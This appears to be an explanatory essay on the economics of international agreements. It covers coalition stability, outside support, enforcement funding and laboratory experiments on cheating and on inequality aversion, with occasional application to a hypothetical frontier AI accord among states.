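Country 4 would lose 0.89 by staying in an agreement with countries 1 and 2. Those two countries would each gain 0.57 by staying, so together they could compensate country 4 and have 0.26 left. With promised payments, three countries could therefore form a stable agreement.

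The paper itself gets a larger agreement by adding a cost of leaving. It justifies this cost on the grounds that leaving damages the leaver's reputation and harms the remaining members, who must split the agreement's operating costs among fewer countries. A cost of 1.42 makes the agreement of all four stable. That is nearly half of country 4's payoff inside the agreement, which is 3.08 before transfers. If members could also pay one another, a leaving cost of about 0.3 each would be enough, because together these costs would only have to cover the shortfall of 1.19.

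The model does not include the operating costs themselves. A country that leaves raises the remaining members' shares of these costs, but this deters it only if it must compensate them or if the shares become so high that they give up the agreement. The second effect can keep all four countries in without any leaving cost. On the paper's payoffs, an agreement between country 4 and two harmed countries is worth 1.31 more to its members than no agreement. With a fixed bill above 1.31, these three would give up the agreement if the third harmed country left, so the agreement of four depends on every harmed country staying. The four can pay a bill of up to 4.11 if they divide it to match their surpluses. A fixed cost can therefore enlarge an agreement in this model too, although its countries choose how much to emit instead of making a yes-or-no choice.

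Even with the leaving cost, pairs remain stable. If there is no agreement at the start, the four-country agreement forms only if country 4 moves first, which has a 19% probability. The payment rule also rewards countries for waiting. When all four take part, country 1 receives 11.81 if it joins second and 14.37 if it joins last.

### When outsiders pay

Outsiders also benefit from members' restraint, so they might pay for more of it. Ansink and Withagen call such outsiders supporters and compare them to countries that help finance a peacekeeping mission but send no troops. They knew of no environmental treaty that non-participants had helped fund.

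Their main example has 50 identical countries that choose how much to restrain themselves. Each unit of restraint is worth 1 to every country, and its cost to the country that exercises it rises with the square of the amount. Without support, three countries form an agreement. If a fourth joined, each member would receive 54 but could get 55.5 by leaving, so each would need 1.5 more to stay, or 6 in total. The fourth country's joining would also raise each remaining outsider's payoff by 6, from 55.5 to 61.5, so a single outsider could pay the full 6 and be no worse off than before.

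Each additional member is harder to pay for. Supporters can sustain an agreement of at most thirteen countries, which requires 33 supporters to pay 24 each and leaves four countries that neither join nor pay. This support raises the total payoff of all 50 countries from 2,763 to 9,183, compared with 62,500 under full cooperation.

This limit depends on what supporters expect to happen if one of them stops paying. Ansink and Withagen assume in the example that the agreement would then lose one member, so no supporter will pay more than it gains from one additional member. Carraro and Siniscalco, who proposed outside support in 1993, assumed that supporters commit to bringing in every country that does not pay. Under that assumption, 16 supporters could sustain an agreement of the other 34 countries. But each supporter would hand over about 1,087 of the 1,172 it received, and Ansink and Withagen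 consider this a very strong form of commitment.

A later version of the support model, in *International environmental agreements with support* (Ansink, Weikard and Withagen, 2019), also lets every non-supporter join. *Supporting Environmental Agreements under Asymmetry and Minimum Participation Rule* (Li, Fujita and Zhang, 2024) explains that in this version an international agency proposes the transfers and threatens to end the scheme if too few countries support it. The threat makes each supporter pivotal to the funding, much as members are pivotal to an agreement.

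Li and colleagues replace the agency with a vote. Their model has two groups of countries, and only those in the group that values restraint more may become supporters, which stay outside the agreement and pay its members. This group first agrees unanimously on a minimum number of supporters, and if fewer come forward, nobody pays. The supporters must gain at least as much from the larger agreement as its members would together gain by leaving if they weren't paid. This is the surplus test, except that outsiders make up the shortfall. In equilibrium, exactly the minimum number of countries pay, and all the others join.

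Fewer supporters are needed when the two groups differ more in how much they benefit. With twenty countries in each group, the paper's rough formula requires at least 14 to pay if all benefit equally, but only 8 if the first group benefits a tenth as much as the second. Members that value restraint less restrain themselves less, so they need smaller payments to stay. Supporters always gain less in percentage terms than members do.

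These models assume that states paid to restrain themselves will do so. But outside money for the enforcer can reduce both membership and the total gain, as in the ten-state example. With a bill of 22, five states join and the ten states gain 93 in total. If outsiders promised unconditionally to cover 2 of the bill, four members could afford the remaining 20, so the fifth would no longer be needed and the total gain would fall to 70. If outsiders paid the whole bill, only three states would join and the total gain would be 47. Outsiders could prevent this drop in membership by paying only if five states joined.

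Outside money is more useful when the states that could join are too few to pay for enforcement themselves. Suppose only four of the ten states engage in the restricted activity. Their combined surplus is 20, so they cannot pay for an enforcer that costs 22. Each of the other six would gain 12 from the agreement, so any one of them could pay the missing 2 and still gain 10. Under a frontier AI agreement, states that cannot train frontier systems would be in the same position as these six, provided they benefit from other states' restraint.

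### What changes if failed talks can restart

In all these models, states have only one chance to agree. If a state refuses to join, the others either sign without it or have no agreement. Kováč and Schmidt (2019), in *A simple dynamic climate cooperation model*, let states try again in the next period. Their model has the same b and c as the basic model, but benefits and costs recur in every period. A state values a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff today, where δ is between zero and one.

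Suppose that all states expect an agreement of k members, and one of the k stays away. The other k − 1 could sign at once and receive b(k − 1) − c in every period. They could also wait one period for the missing state and then receive bk − c in every period. They prefer to wait if

δ(bk − c) > b(k − 1) − c

The agreement must also be worth signing in the first place, so k has to be at least c/b. Together, these conditions allow any size for which

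c/b ≤ k < c/b + 1/(1 − δ)

If δ is zero, this is the result of the basic model. In the ten-state example, δ = 0.5 allows three or four members, and δ = 0.9 allows any number from three to ten. With δ = 0.9, nine states that signed without the tenth would receive 20 per period, worth 200 in total, while waiting a period and signing with all ten is worth 207. The nine would therefore wait, so the tenth state cannot free ride by staying away. It would only delay the agreement and lose one period's gain of 23.

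A fixed enforcement bill slightly strengthens this threat, because the missing state would have contributed money as well as restraint. With a bill of 22, nine members would each receive 17.56 per period and ten would each receive 20.8. The nine are then willing to wait for the tenth if δ is above 0.844, compared with 0.870 if compliance is free.

Patience makes large agreements possible, but the three-member agreement and no agreement also remain stable at every value of δ. States hold out for a ten-member agreement only if they expect the other nine to take part in the next round. The simple model also assumes that the same states would be expected to join in every round.

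Kováč and Schmidt also study a version in which a new lottery chooses the prospective members in each round. A state that signs now gives up the chance of being an outsider in the next round, so it demands a larger agreement as compensation. States also lose from delay, which makes them willing to accept a smaller one. Large agreements can still be stable if states are patient enough.

The model's result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that an agreement ends negotiations permanently, so states that sign a small one give up the chance of a better one. If nine states could sign now and admit the tenth later, they would have no reason to wait. The second is that the contract is binding, and Kováč and Schmidt state that compliance is therefore not an issue. Their result concerns how many states sign, so an enforcer would still have to make those states comply.

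Kováč and Schmidt acknowledge that such models are sensitive to small differences in how negotiations work. Battaglini and Harstad obtain large agreements only in a more complex model that includes investment in technology, and Kováč and Schmidt trace the difference to a detail in how the two models treat short-term agreements. They suggest that real negotiations may be just as sensitive, which might help explain why the Copenhagen climate summit failed and the Paris one succeeded.

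### Free riding on the enforcer's funding

The calculations with an enforcer assumed that it is funded. But a working enforcer benefits every member, including one that has not paid, so each would like the others to fund it. Hiring an enforcer to stop members from free riding on others' restraint therefore creates a second problem, free riding on the enforcer's budget. Akira Okada addressed this problem in a 1993 analysis of the many-player prisoners' dilemma, in which players can decline to take part in founding the enforcement agency.

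In McEvoy and Stranlund's model, members pay in advance and can call off the agreement if someone has not paid, so a pivotal state gains nothing by refusing to pay.

This solution is harder to maintain once the enforcer is running and needs money every year. In the example with a fixed bill of 22, five members pay 4.4 each, and a single missed payment leaves the enforcer short. The members might therefore set contributions at 5.5, so that four payments are enough. This reserve protects the agreement against an accidental default, but it also makes deliberate default more tempting, because any one member can withhold its 5.5 without harming enforcement. If two members do so, the enforcer receives only 16.5 and can't operate.

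Outside funding has the same weakness. In Ansink and Withagen's example, one supporter is enough to bring in the fourth member, so a second or third would gain nothing by paying and would prefer to free ride. Li and colleagues' model prevents this by requiring a minimum number of supporters, but only if the supporters keep their promise to pay once enough of them have come forward. The paper relies on supporters' concern for their reputation to ensure that they do.

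Supporters also risk paying a state that joins, takes the payment and then doesn't restrain itself, which Ansink and Withagen describe as taking the money and running. They suggest that a third party could manage a fund and pay members only if they met their targets, but they leave this out of the model as too tedious. The third party would have to find out who had met the targets, so supporters would still need to pay for verification.

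## A laboratory test of member-financed enforcement

The theory assumes that each state works out its best choice and expects the others to do the same. McEvoy and colleagues tested whether people behave that way in an experiment that gave 160 students the model's payoffs. The results contradict the main prediction, which was that paid enforcement would raise contributions to a common benefit from three per group to six. Groups with paid enforcement averaged 2.46 contributions, compared with 4.10 for groups with free compliance.

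### How the experiment worked

The students played in groups of ten, each at a computer. In every round a student could contribute one unit of an unnamed product, which cost the contributor 7 experimental dollars and gave everyone in the group 3. The group size, benefit and cost match N, b and c in the ten-state example, and contributing corresponds to a state's restraint. The instructions described the choice in neutral terms so that opinions about public goods would not influence the students' decisions.

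At the start of each round, students had one minute to agree or refuse to contribute. The screen showed how many of the others had agreed, had refused or were still undecided. Anyone who let the time run out counted as refusing. The agreement formed if the number who agreed reached the participation threshold the experimenters had announced. Otherwise nobody contributed and everyone earned 8. Students could not talk to each other. The groups changed after every round so that the same ten people never met twice, which made it hard to build a reputation.

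Forty students played each of four treatments (versions of the game with different rules). Each treatment had four groups and 13 rounds, which gave 52 group results.

| Treatment | Cost of contributing | Enforcement fee | Members required | Can members cheat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free compliance, low cost | 7 | 0 | 3 | no |
| Free compliance, high cost | 15.08 | 0 | 6 | no |
| Paid enforcement | 7 | 8.08 | 6 | yes |
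| Paid enforcement, all required | 7 | 8.08 | 10 | yes |

When enforcement was free, students who had agreed to contribute did so automatically. Under paid enforcement, they decided privately whether to keep their promise. Each member then faced an 80% chance of an audit, with a fine of 6 for cheating. The expected fine was therefore 4.8, more than the 4 that a member gained by cheating. Each member also paid an enforcement fee of 8.08. The fee and the contribution together cost 15.08, slightly more than the 15 that each member would receive in an agreement of five, so the smallest workable agreement had six members.

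The high-cost version of free compliance also charges members 15.08 and requires six members, but they cannot cheat. Comparing it with paid enforcement isolates the effect of being able to cheat, while comparing it with the low-cost version isolates the combined effect of a higher cost and a higher threshold. Requiring all ten to join departs from the theory, in which an agreement of ten would not be stable at these costs.

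### Fewer agreements and more cheating than predicted

| Treatment | Agreements formed | Average members when formed | Members who complied | Average contributions per round | Predicted contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free compliance, low cost | 96.2% | 4.26 | automatic | 4.10 | 3 |
| Free compliance, high cost | 61.5% | 6.19 | automatic | 3.81 | 6 |
| Paid enforcement | 53.8% | 6.68 | 68.4% | 2.46 | 6 |
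| Paid enforcement, all required | 88.5% | 10 | 71.3% | 6.31 | 10 |

The agreements that formed under paid enforcement had more members than those under low-cost free compliance, as McEvoy and Stranlund predicted. But under paid enforcement an agreement formed in only 28 of the 52 rounds, compared with 50 of 52 under low-cost free compliance, and 31.6% of the members then cheated.

Average contributions under paid enforcement were 3.54 units below the predicted six. In the high-cost treatment with no opportunity to cheat, they were 2.19 units below the same prediction. McEvoy and colleagues therefore attribute 2.19 units, or 62% of the shortfall, to the higher cost and threshold, and the remaining 1.35 to the opportunity to cheat.

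The proportions change if one compares paid enforcement with what students actually did under low-cost free compliance. They contributed 1.64 units less under paid enforcement. The higher cost and threshold account for 0.29 of this, too little to distinguish from chance, and the opportunity to cheat accounts for 1.35, as before. So the higher cost and threshold mostly explain why contributions did not rise as predicted, while the opportunity to cheat explains why they fell.

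Most of that 1.35-unit difference comes from broken promises. If the 59 members who cheated had contributed, the average would have been 1.13 units higher. The rest comes from slightly lower total membership, 187 over all rounds compared with 198 in the high-cost treatment.

The table shows who bore the loss by giving average earnings in the rounds in which an agreement formed, with the expected fine deducted from what cheats earned. The total gain, calculated from these averages, is the ten students' combined earnings minus the 80 (8 each) they would have earned without an agreement. It is averaged over all 52 rounds, including those in which no agreement formed.

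| Treatment | Complying member | Cheat | Outsider | Predicted total gain | Actual total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free compliance, low cost | 14.73 | – | 20.07 | 69 | 94 |
| Free compliance, high cost | 11.70 | – | 26.24 | 90 | 57 |
| Paid enforcement | 7.67 | 7.86 | 21.06 | 90 | 22 |
| Paid enforcement, all required | 15.46 | 13.93 | – | 149 | 62 |

Under paid enforcement with a threshold of six, members earned no more than they would have without an agreement, whether they complied or cheated, and outsiders received the whole gain. In theory, outsiders should have earned the most, but each member should still have earned almost 3 more than without an agreement.

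### Refusing a profitable agreement

With a threshold of six, an agreement fails once five students have refused. The fifth to refuse gives up a possible gain of 2.92, since six members who all comply earn 10.92 each instead of 8. Yet agreements failed this way in 20 of the 52 rounds of the high-cost treatment, even though members could not cheat in that treatment.

McEvoy's *Not It* examines the order in which students decided whether to join. Its two treatments have the same rules and results as the two free-compliance treatments, and probably come from the same sessions. In theory, students should hurry to refuse, because the rest must then join to save the agreement. The first seven to decide should refuse if three members are needed, and the first four if six are needed.

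When only three members were needed, most students in the first four positions joined, and 70% of the agreements had more members than necessary. When six were needed, at least half of the students at each of the first four positions refused. Of the agreements that formed, 88% had exactly six members, and 41% depended on the last person's decision. The higher threshold made students behave more like the self-interested players in the theory, so agreements failed more often.

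Earlier studies also found that higher thresholds lead to fewer agreements, and usually attributed this to poor coordination. McEvoy doubts that explanation here because students could see how many others had joined. Some may have blocked the agreement to stop outsiders from profiting. An outsider earned 7 more than a member in the low-cost treatment and about 15 more in the high-cost one. But the cost, the threshold and this gap all rose together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011) examines the role of inequality aversion.

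Acting on resentment also cost students little. Ten experimental dollars were worth one US dollar, so the fifth student to refuse gave up at most 29 cents. In the high-cost treatment, students were more likely to join when more of the others had already joined, which suggests that early commitments can encourage later ones.

Fear of being cheated seems to have kept few students from joining agreements. Agreements formed in 53.8% of rounds when members could cheat and in 61.5% when they could not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Given how many members cheated, more caution would have been justified.

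### What one cheat does to an agreement of six

The payoff table that students saw shows how little cheating a six-member agreement can withstand. The figures below for cheats are averages of their earnings with and without an audit.

| Cheats among the six members | Each complying member | Each cheat | Each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | – | 26 |
| 1 | 8 | 10.2 | 23 |
| 2 | 5 | 7.2 | 20 |
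| 3 | 2 | 4.2 | 17 |

If one member cheats, each complying member's earnings fall from 11 to 8, which is what everyone earns without an agreement. This does not depend on the numbers in the experiment, because in the basic model a member's net gain is always less than b, and each breach costs everyone else b. One breach therefore leaves the complying members of the smallest workable agreement slightly worse off than if they had never signed.

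At the observed rate of cheating, about two members of a six-member agreement would cheat. A member who complied could then expect to earn roughly 6.2, and the agreement would need a seventh member before complying earned more than having no agreement. The theory's stable size leaves no margin for cheating because the theory assumes that no one cheats.

The high rate of cheating is harder to explain, and McEvoy and colleagues regard it as a puzzle. Compared with complying, cheating offered a one-in-five chance of earning 4 experimental dollars more and a four-in-five chance of earning 2 less. The average loss from cheating was only 0.8 experimental dollars, or 8 US cents. A risk-averse member has even more reason to comply than the risk-neutral player in the theory, so risk aversion cannot explain the cheating. Students knew the chance of an audit and the size of the fine, but nobody told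 them the expected fine, and some may have misjudged it.

Experience did little to discourage cheating. Cheats earned about as much as complying members on average, and students could see on the results screen how many members had kept their promise. Contributions under paid enforcement were lower in the last four rounds than in the first four, although the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Membership did not change significantly. Students may have become less willing to comply as they saw others cheat, but the experiment was not designed to test this.

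The experimenters also raised negative earnings to zero so that nobody would lose money, which removed the deterrent to cheating when hardly anyone complied. If only one other member contributed, a member earned nothing by complying and 0.6 on average by cheating. At the observed compliance rate, a member of a six-member agreement would be in such a situation only about 4% of the time, so the rule probably explains little of the cheating.

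McEvoy and colleagues conclude that agreements may need stricter enforcement than the theory suggests. They did not test whether more audits or a larger fine would work better. More audits would use up most of members' gains. If an 80% chance of an audit costs each member 8.08 and the price rises in proportion, as it does in the model, auditing everyone would cost each member 10.10, and each of six complying members would gain 0.90 instead of 2.92. A larger fine would avoid that expense if the enforcer could collect it.

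### Requiring everyone to join

When all ten students had to agree, any one of them could block the agreement, but it still formed in 46 of 52 rounds, far more often than with a threshold of six. Compliance hardly changed, but in a group of ten, more members can cheat before those who comply are worse off. Each member gains 14.92 if everyone complies, so those who comply still benefit when four others cheat, and on average about three did.

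McEvoy and colleagues think agreements formed more often because nobody could profit by staying out. The money lost by blocking an agreement may also have mattered. A student who refused now gave up as much as 14.92, about $1.49, compared with 29 cents when six members were needed. The experiment does not show which had the greater effect.

The treatment that required everyone to join produced the highest contributions, 6.31 per round, but its total gain of 62 was well below the 94 under low-cost free compliance. Ten members had to pay the fee, and almost three in ten contributed nothing. Requiring everyone to join made paid enforcement work better, but not enough to make up for its cost.

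The students also could not abandon the rule. If nine agreed and the tenth refused, the nine could each have gained 11.92 by going ahead and complying, but the software prevented this. Governments could lower such a threshold later, so the 88.5% success rate applies only where members cannot change the threshold.

### A large fee that nobody chose to pay

The fee of 8.08 was higher than the cost of contributing, which was 7. A frontier AI accord would match this only in the extreme case where inspection cost each member more than the commercial and military advantage it gave up. The fee in the experiment raised the stable size from three to six, but a fee of 5 would have raised it only to four. The results therefore provide little evidence about agreements with moderate enforcement costs.

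The students also did not decide whether to pay. The experimenters built the fee into the earnings table, and the instructions did not mention it. Members could not withhold their payments or choose a cheaper enforcer, so the experiment did not test whether they would free ride on others' contributions to the enforcer's budget. The experimenters fixed the threshold too, whereas members in the theory decide whether to go ahead.

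One number in the working paper does not fit the rest. It gives α, the number of audits that one dollar buys, as 0.619. According to the paper's own formula, x = (c − b)/(αf), the fee would then be

4/(0.619 × 6) ≈ 1.08

and not 8.08. The difference is 7, the cost of contributing, so the authors may have used c + x where they needed x. With a fee of 1.08, the stable agreement would have had three members, just as under free compliance.

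The error does not invalidate the comparison between treatments, because the students' earnings and the threshold of six are both consistent with a fee of 8.08. But anyone reusing the stated α should check it against the journal article, which McEvoy and colleagues published in *Oxford Economic Papers* in 2011. The article's abstract gives the same main conclusions as the working paper.

### From students to governments

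The statistical tests make the results look more certain than they are. They treat the 52 group results in each treatment as independent, although the same 40 people produced them in two sessions. A few influential students or an unusual session could have affected many rounds. The difference between 50 agreements and 28 is probably too large to be due to chance, but the smaller differences are less certain.

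The students earned about 23 dollars each. Their behaviour is still relevant to the theory, because its predictions follow from the payoffs and not from anything peculiar to governments. They could see the payoffs and how many others had joined, and they had answered practice questions. If they did not behave as predicted, similar payoffs are not enough reason to assume that governments will.

The experiment gives no reason to expect that 54% of treaties with paid enforcement would form, or that a third of their members would cheat. Governments can negotiate for years and will deal with each other again, while the experiment ruled out communication and made reputations hard to build. Governments also have advisers who can calculate an expected fine, and their stakes are far larger than the students' eight cents. In other ways the students' decisions were easier, because they knew exactly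 what each outcome was worth, every audit was accurate, and the software deducted fines automatically.

The result can also depend on who participates. *The endogenous formation of common pool resource coalitions* (Chávez, Murphy and colleagues, 2023) compared fishers with students in an experiment about sharing a resource. The fishers often paid for monitoring, which reduced poaching, and members of their coalitions generally earned more. The students formed coalitions less often and seldom paid for monitoring, even when it would have been profitable.

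## Other experiments on paying for monitoring and sanctions

In the experiment on member-financed enforcement, the experimenters set the fee and the participation threshold. Other experiments have let players decide whether to have an enforcer, how many members an agreement needs, or who should punish free riders. Players usually accept such arrangements when everyone takes part, but they are much less willing to join one that lets others benefit without contributing, even when joining would earn them more.

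### Creating an enforcer by vote

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, let groups of four decide whether to create an enforcer. In each round, every player received 20 points and could contribute any number of them to a common benefit. Each point contributed gave each of the four players 0.4 points in one treatment and 0.65 in the other. Players first announced whether they were willing to join the enforcer. The volunteers learned how many they were and then voted on whether to create it, which required unanimity. If it was created, they split its cost of 2 points equally and had to contribute everything they had, while the other players could contribute any amount. The same four people played together for 20 rounds.

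The table shows what each player gains compared with a round in which nobody contributes, assuming that outsiders contribute nothing.

| Members | Member's gain, low return | Outsider's gain, low return | Member's gain, high return | Outsider's gain, high return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −5 | 16 | 5 | 26 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 24 | 18.3 | 39 |
| 4 | 11.5 | – | 31.5 | – |

The stable size is three at the low return and two at the high return. Both sizes would be the same if the enforcer were free, because 2 points is small next to a contribution of 20. The experiment therefore tests whether players will create and pay for an enforcer, but not how its price affects membership.

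Groups created an enforcer in 43% of rounds at the low return and 60% at the high return, and more often as they gained experience. Most of these enforcers had more members than the theory predicts. All four players were members in 83% of cases at the low return and 68% at the high return.

| Number of volunteers | Enforcer approved, low return | Enforcer approved, high return |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 38% |
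| 3 | 23% | 37% |
| 4 | 69% | 91% |

Kosfeld and colleagues also asked players how many volunteers they expected. On average, volunteers put the chance that all four players would volunteer at 65% in one treatment and 61% in the other, and the chance of the stable size at only 22% and 12%. Full membership was therefore probably not an accident caused by players aiming for a smaller group and too many volunteering.

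At the low return, the option of creating an enforcer doubled average contributions, from 5.0 points in groups without it to 10.6. At the high return, contributions rose only from 12.4 to 14.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Members of high-return groups that failed to create an enforcer contributed 8.5 points on average, less than members of groups that never had the option. The failed vote may have discouraged them, or they may have been less cooperative to begin with.

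Members could not cheat in these treatments. In a further treatment with 52 players, members could hold points back, but the enforcer always punished them effectively. These players learned more slowly but otherwise behaved much like those in the earlier treatments. In the member-financed experiment, where a cheat had a one-in-five chance of escaping an audit, nearly a third of members cheated. Punishment may work better when it is certain than when it is only likely, though the two experiments differ in many other ways.

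### Why players reject a profitable agreement

Kosfeld and colleagues explain the rejections by inequality aversion, meaning a dislike of unequal payoffs. In a model that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999, a player who is behind others feels worse off than its own payoff suggests. The loss is the average amount by which the other players are ahead, multiplied by a number α that measures how much the player minds. (The model also includes a smaller dislike of being ahead.) If outsiders are ahead of members by d, a member of an agreement with s of N players values it at

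its own gain − αd(N − s)/(N − 1)

In the low-return treatment, each member of a three-member enforcer gains 3.33 points, and the outsider ends up 20.67 points ahead of each member. Averaged over the three other players, that gap is 6.89 points, so a member prefers no enforcer if α is above 0.48. In the high-return treatment, α must be above 2.66 for a member to prefer no enforcer. The paper reports 2.23, which is what its formula gives for a return of 0.6, but the players faced a return of 0.65.

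An α of 2.66 means that a player minds being behind the others by an average of one point more than twice as much as losing a point. Few people are likely to feel that strongly, yet 63% of the votes on a three-member enforcer at the high return ended in rejection. Some players may have rejected it for tactical reasons. Because the groups stayed together, three volunteers could refuse to go ahead and hope that the fourth would join in the next round. At the high return, each would lose 18.33 points by waiting one round, then gain an extra 13.17 points in every later round if the fourth joined. The same reasoning supports large agreements in Kováč and Schmidt's model of repeated negotiations.

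Players' willingness to reject a small agreement can make a larger one stable, whether their motive is resentment or tactics. Kosfeld and colleagues prove that, in a group of four, two players sufficiently averse to a small agreement are enough. If any one player stays out, at least one averse player is among the other three and will vote against going ahead. The agreement therefore needs all four players, so nobody can free ride by staying out. But if someone still refuses to join, the averse players will also prevent any enforcer from being created.

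An enforcement fee can add to the resentment, because members pay it and outsiders don't. In the ten-state example with free compliance, a state would reject the three-member agreement if its α were above 0.37. With a fee of 5, the four members break even, so even the slightest aversion would lead a member to reject the agreement. But with a fixed bill of 22, each of the five members still gains 3.6 and would reject the agreement only if its α were above 0.57. Whether paying for enforcement makes an agreement harder to accept therefore depends on how much members have left after paying.

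### The effect of the outsiders' advantage

In the earlier laboratory treatments with free compliance, agreements formed less often when the cost, the threshold and the outsiders' advantage rose together. *Inequality Aversion and Coalition Formation* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2016) adds two treatments to the existing two to separate the effect of the threshold from that of the outsiders' advantage. All four use groups of ten that change after every round, and members cannot cheat. The table gives the share of rounds in which an agreement formed.

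| | Outsiders earn 7 more than members | Outsiders earn 15 more than members |
|---|---|---|
| Three members required | 96.2% | 75.0% |
| Six members required | 86.5% | 61.5% |

Raising the outsiders' advantage from 7 to 15 reduced the formation rate by 21 percentage points when the agreement needed three members and by 25 when it needed six. The rate fell even though members of the smallest workable agreement gained slightly more when the advantage was large (3 instead of 2), so students gave up more by refusing. Tactics cannot explain much of the drop, because the same ten people never met twice. The larger advantage also discouraged students from joining when the agreement did not need them. With a threshold of three, agreements that formed averaged 4.26 members when outsiders earned 7 more and 3.23 when they earned 15 more.

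The two new treatments took place at a different university, which could have distorted the comparison. Students there faced the larger advantage when the threshold was three and the smaller one when it was six. If they were more or less cooperative than the other students, the measured effect of the advantage would have been too large at one threshold and too small at the other, but the two effects were about equal. The journal version, *The Role of Payoff Inequality in the Formation of Coalitions* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2020), draws the same conclusion about the outsiders' advantage.

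The results for the threshold do not fit the model. Inequality aversion should cause fewer refusals when an agreement needs more members, because there are fewer outsiders to resent. With the smaller advantage, a student needs an α above 0.64 to block an agreement of six, compared with 0.37 for an agreement of three. Yet agreements of six formed less often than agreements of three at both levels of the advantage, although the differences are too small to be sure of. McEvoy and Stranlund suspect that students found it harder to coordinate when an agreement needed more members.

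Another possible reason is that a higher threshold gives more people the power to block an agreement. If one student in five refuses every agreement that leaves outsiders, a random group of three includes at least one such student 49% of the time, and a group of six 74% of the time. These figures overstate how often agreements would fail, because a student who objects can refuse early and become an outsider without blocking anything. But a higher threshold can still do harm this way, even if it makes each person less resentful.

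### When players choose the threshold

McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2015), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements*, note that almost all international environmental treaties take effect only when a minimum number of countries have ratified them. The Kyoto Protocol needed 55 parties that accounted for 55% of emissions in 1990. In the 2011 working paper, groups of six voted on this minimum before deciding whether to join. The players could see one another's intended votes for a minute, and the number with the most votes became the minimum.

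Contributing cost a player 10 and gave everyone in the group about 4.5. In half the treatments, every contribution added to the benefit. In the other half, only the first three did, so the best agreement had three members and three outsiders. There was no enforcer to pay, and members contributed automatically.

| | All six contributions useful | Only three contributions useful |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the best threshold | 61% | 43% |
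| Rounds in which the best threshold won | 72% | 49% |
| Rounds in which an agreement formed | 85% | 47.5% |
| Share of the possible gain achieved | about 80% | about 32% |

The last row is a new calculation from the paper's figures. McEvoy and colleagues report efficiencies of 87.5% and 68.7%, which include the money players would have had without any agreement. They compare their 87.5% with the average of 60.5% for Kosfeld's groups, which excludes this money. When both figures exclude it, voting on the threshold still did better, by 80% to 60.5%.

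When only three contributions were useful, groups still adopted a threshold of six in about a quarter of rounds. Each member gains 3.5 from either a three-member or a six-member agreement. With six members, however, three more players contribute at a cost of 10 each, and nobody benefits from their contributions. The group's total gain is therefore 21 instead of 51, so these groups gave up well over half of the possible gain to ensure that nobody could free ride.

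Groups adopted the threshold of three in 59 rounds, but an agreement formed in only 28 of them. In 18 of the 31 failures, the player who blocked the agreement had voted for that threshold. A player who cared only about money would never block, since joining would have earned 3.5 more. An inequality-averse player might vote for the threshold, hoping that three others will form the agreement, and then block because they would rather have no agreement than be one of the three.

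The figures come from only 12 groups that played 20 rounds each, so a few stubborn players could have changed them a lot. McEvoy and colleagues suggest that some real treaties may set their thresholds inefficiently high to limit what outsiders gain. They cite the convention protecting the north-east Atlantic's marine environment, which needed all 13 parties to ratify it.

### More players make agreement harder

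Kosfeld's groups had only four players. In *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation* (2025), Detemple and Kosfeld repeated the experiment with groups of four, eight and twelve. They adjusted the returns so that an agreement covering a given share of the group was equally profitable at every size, and half the group was always enough for a profitable agreement. Each member paid a fee of 1 point and contributed 10. As before, a single volunteer could block the enforcer.

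| Players | Enforcer created | All players volunteered | Approved when at least three-quarters but not all volunteered | Groups with at least one persistent objector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39% | 37% | 44% | 42% |
| 8 | 15% | 12% | 11% | 77% |
| 12 | 11% | 2% | 13% | 90% |

People in larger groups were not noticeably more averse to leaving someone out. At every group size, about 20% of the players who voted on enforcers covering most of the group always voted against them, though they almost always voted in favour when everyone had volunteered. But larger groups were more likely to have at least one such objector among the volunteers. If 11 of 12 players volunteered, each could have gained 11 points, nearly as much as the 13 available with full membership, and one objector could still block the enforcer.

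In the larger groups, failed votes were also less effective at persuading outsiders to volunteer. After a failed vote, 28% of those who had not volunteered did so in the next round, compared with 45% in groups of four. Average contributions were 5.99 points in groups of four and 2.40 in groups of twelve.

The groups of four may be the closer comparison for a frontier AI accord as long as few states can train frontier systems. If one volunteer objected to an agreement among eleven states, the other ten could normally sign without it, but the experiment's unanimity rule prevented this.

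*On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* finds that few players joined coalitions when the rules required members to contribute everything that would benefit the members as a group.

### Deposits in place of fines

All these experiments gave players an enforcer whose decisions they could not escape. A refundable deposit could replace a fine that a state might refuse to pay. In *Providing Public Goods in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, Anke Gerber and Philipp Wichardt (2009) propose a theoretical version that requires a deposit from every player. If anyone refuses to pay, those who paid get a refund and there is no agreement.

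In the ten-state example, a member gains 4 by cheating, so a deposit of slightly more than 4 is enough to deter cheating if everyone can see who has complied. A state that refuses to pay the deposit gives up the 23 it would gain from restraint by all ten. Each state is pivotal, so in theory all ten pay the deposit and comply.

Todd Cherry and David McEvoy (2013) tested refundable deposits in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* and found that they increased cooperation. Members still need inspections to find out who has complied, and they must trust the body that holds the deposits to return them.

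### A shared punisher or individual punishment

Players can also punish free riders themselves, which costs nothing unless somebody misbehaves. A punisher that the players fund jointly costs money even when everyone complies, and some players may leave others to fund it.

Arne Traulsen, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski (2012) compared peer punishment, in which players punish free riders individually, with pool punishment, in which they pay in advance into a fund that does so, in *An Economic Experiment Reveals that Humans Prefer Pool Punishment to Maintain the Social Order*. Players preferred the fund when it also punished those who contributed to the common benefit but not to the fund. In treaty terms, members paid for the enforcer when failing to pay was itself a punishable breach.

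A shared punisher can be cheap if it punishes sparingly. In *Gun for Hire*, James Andreoni and Laura Gee (2012) let groups hire one that penalised only the lowest contributor, by just enough that the player would have earned more by contributing more than the next lowest. No one then wants to contribute the least, so in theory everyone contributes fully and the punisher never has to punish anyone. Groups paid for it more than 70% of the time, and it raised their welfare by 15% to 40%. Most of this gain came from a fall in individual punishment, which cost both the punishers and their targets money.

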